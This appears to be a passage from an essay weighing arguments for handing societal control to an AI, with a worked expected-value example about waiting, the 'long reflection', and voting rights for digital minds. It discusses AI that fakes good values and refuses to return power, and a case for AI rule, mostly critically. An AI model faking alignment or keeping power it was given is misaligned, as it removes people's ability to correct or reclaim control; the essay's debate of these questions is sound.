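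The two situations are less alike than he suggests. Citizens of a working democracy can hand over power whenever they decide to, and only an AI they have trained for the purpose has to accept it. Once an AI controls the police, people can get power back only if the AI is willing to return it or unable to keep it.

A legal way back is also least reliable when people most need it. An AI with good values that had made a mistake would probably respect a lawful vote to end its rule, but one that had only pretended to have good values would not. Bentham's Bulldog answers that anyone who doubts that training can make an AI respect the way back should also doubt its alignment, and so shouldn't hand over power yet. That is consistent, but it means that the way back protects people only from honest mistakes, and they must rely on the original tests for everything else.

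His reply is much stronger when the humans are Calder and his friends. If Calder is about to get an obedient AI that makes his rule permanent, power left "in human hands" will stay in his. So it matters whether the alternative to handing control to an AI is a democracy that can still change course or a permanent tyranny. Most people who argue that a handoff is irreversible assume the alternative is a democracy.

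### The price of waiting

Suppose handing control to the AI now has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100, and otherwise leads to one worth 0. Waiting for better evidence about the AI would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent. But in the meantime a person might seize control, misuse it and lock in a future worth 10.

Handing over now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If *r* is the chance that the misuser succeeds, waiting is worth 95 × (1 − *r*) + 10 × *r* = 95 − 85*r*. Waiting is therefore better if *r* is below 15 ÷ 85, or about 18 per cent. If Calder had a 5 per cent chance each month of seizing the system for good, *r* would be about 14 per cent after three months and 19 per cent after four. The directors would then do better to wait three months than to hand over now, but not to wait four.

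The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the misuser's chance is below |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Handing over now has only a 50% chance of success | 53% |
| Waiting raises the chance of success only to 85% | 7% |
| The misuser's future is worth −100 | 8% |
| People can undo half of all failed handoffs, now or later, and then get a future worth 80 | 10% |

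After the incidents of 2026, 80 per cent looks generous for a system that the directors have had only a few weeks to examine. At 50 per cent, they should wait unless Calder is more likely than not to win. But if nobody has a good way to test for hidden aims, six more months of testing may teach them very little, and even a small risk from Calder could outweigh that benefit.

The example also assumes that handing over now puts the system out of the misuser's reach, but Calder's soldiers could seize a system that the directors had just put in charge. If the chance of seizure, *r*, were the same either way, handing over now would be worth 80 − 70*r*. Waiting would be worth 15 × (1 − *r*) more, so it would be better unless seizure were certain. The risk of seizure therefore favours handing over now only to the extent that waiting increases it. The directors can reduce that extra risk by locking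 the system away or sharing control of it.

Another assumption is that waiting would turn out as well as an early handoff. Bentham's Bulldog worries that efforts to prevent a handoff in the short term make it less likely ever to happen. By his own guesses, a future in which people kept control permanently would score less than 1 on this scale, below even the misuser's 10. The 10 is invented, so the comparison is rough. Someone who thinks a free people may reasonably decline to hand over control would score that future far higher, so the two could disagree about whether to wait even if they agreed about every risk in the table.

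### A long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a much longer wait, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything permanent, such as settling other star systems. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)". In interviews from 2018 that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere suggested perhaps a million years. He argued that if civilisation might last for billions of years, 10,000 years is like the few minutes a person should spend thinking before choosing a career.

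Like Bentham's Bulldog, MacAskill thinks people today are probably making serious moral mistakes, as even Aristotle did when he defended slavery. But he drew a different conclusion. In 2018 he said that if people had obedient AI running the economy, telling it to work out what was right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He wanted AI to produce arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements, or at least handed them over to AI only gradually, over a very long time.

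It is hard to see how humanity would reach a long reflection, and *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether any path to one exists. Somebody would have to stop every country and company from racing ahead for centuries. Hanson (2021), who rejects the plan in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, says MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could also make its own rule permanent, which is the danger the reflection is meant to prevent.

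The reflection might also fail to produce wisdom. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. People who never try anything new get little evidence that they are wrong, so a society that had only debated for 3,000 years might settle on the views that were most fun to defend.

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming to legislate for humanity without its consent. This objection is stronger against shaping everyone's values than against asking for a delay, because a delay leaves more for other people to decide. But a delay of centuries would also be imposed on people who wanted to settle Mars or needed a medicine that the delay held up.

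The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects to the common argument that humanity should keep its options open so that wiser descendants can decide. His objection applies to any kind of waiting. Gloor argues that if thoughtful and kind people end up in control, most of the terrible futures will already have been avoided. He thinks the futures to worry about are those in which things go wrong by accident and become irreversible before anybody has reflected.

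By 2026 MacAskill treated the long reflection as only one version of a good halfway stage. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes more modest ways to keep options open, such as explicitly temporary commitments. The directors can't arrange a long reflection, and Calder certainly wouldn't allow one. But they could keep an urgent decision from becoming permanent, for example by locking the system for a year under terms that lapse unless the legislature renews them.

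### Political rights for digital minds

Digital minds may also have a claim to steer the future. Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly all the conscious beings who ever live will probably be digital, since computers could run them in enormous numbers. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. If such minds can suffer, a future in which only humans vote would exclude almost everyone it affected. Giving digital minds political rights would fit the liberal tradition, and it would also hand most decisions to AI without a coup, because they would so greatly outnumber humans.

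Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a small chance matters when there would be so many digital minds. That is a good reason to avoid cruelty to them, but people haven't yet decided how many to create. He says that in a world full of digital minds, the only way to prevent a handoff would be to deny them rights. People could also decide not to create so many. A country may owe fair treatment to the digital minds that exist without being obliged to create a billion more, who would outvote everyone else.

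Votes for digital minds would also be easy to abuse, because the minds can be copied. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that started 200 million copies of a loyal model the night before an election would control 80 per cent of the vote. MacAskill expects the makers of digital minds to be able to choose the minds' preferences, so the makers would in effect control their votes. Calder would welcome such a reform. A legislature could reduce the danger by counting all copies of a model as one voter, or by giving digital minds a fixed share of seats, though either rule would be unfair to copies that had become different individuals.

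Moral standing doesn't always bring a vote. Children and foreign visitors have rights that the state must respect, but they can't vote. Children will get the vote later, though, and foreigners can usually vote in their own country, while digital minds might never get a vote at all. Others have often done a poor job of protecting the interests of people who can't vote. While nobody can tell whether digital minds have interests to protect, an independent advocate who can go to court on their behalf might be a reasonable start.

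Bentham's Bulldog also suggests dividing the universe, with people keeping the solar system and AI deciding what to do with the rest. Many people would probably accept this, since few have plans that extend beyond the solar system. But if people had given up the power to enforce the agreement, they would have to trust the AI to go on leaving them the solar system.

Even if digital minds deserve a share in steering, that isn't an argument for putting the directors' system in charge. A billion digital citizens with a vote each would share power with people and with one another, but under a single AI with the final say, they would be as subject to its will as the humans were. If the directors' system has interests of its own, the directors may owe it a hearing before they lock it away, but that wouldn't entitle it to command the police.
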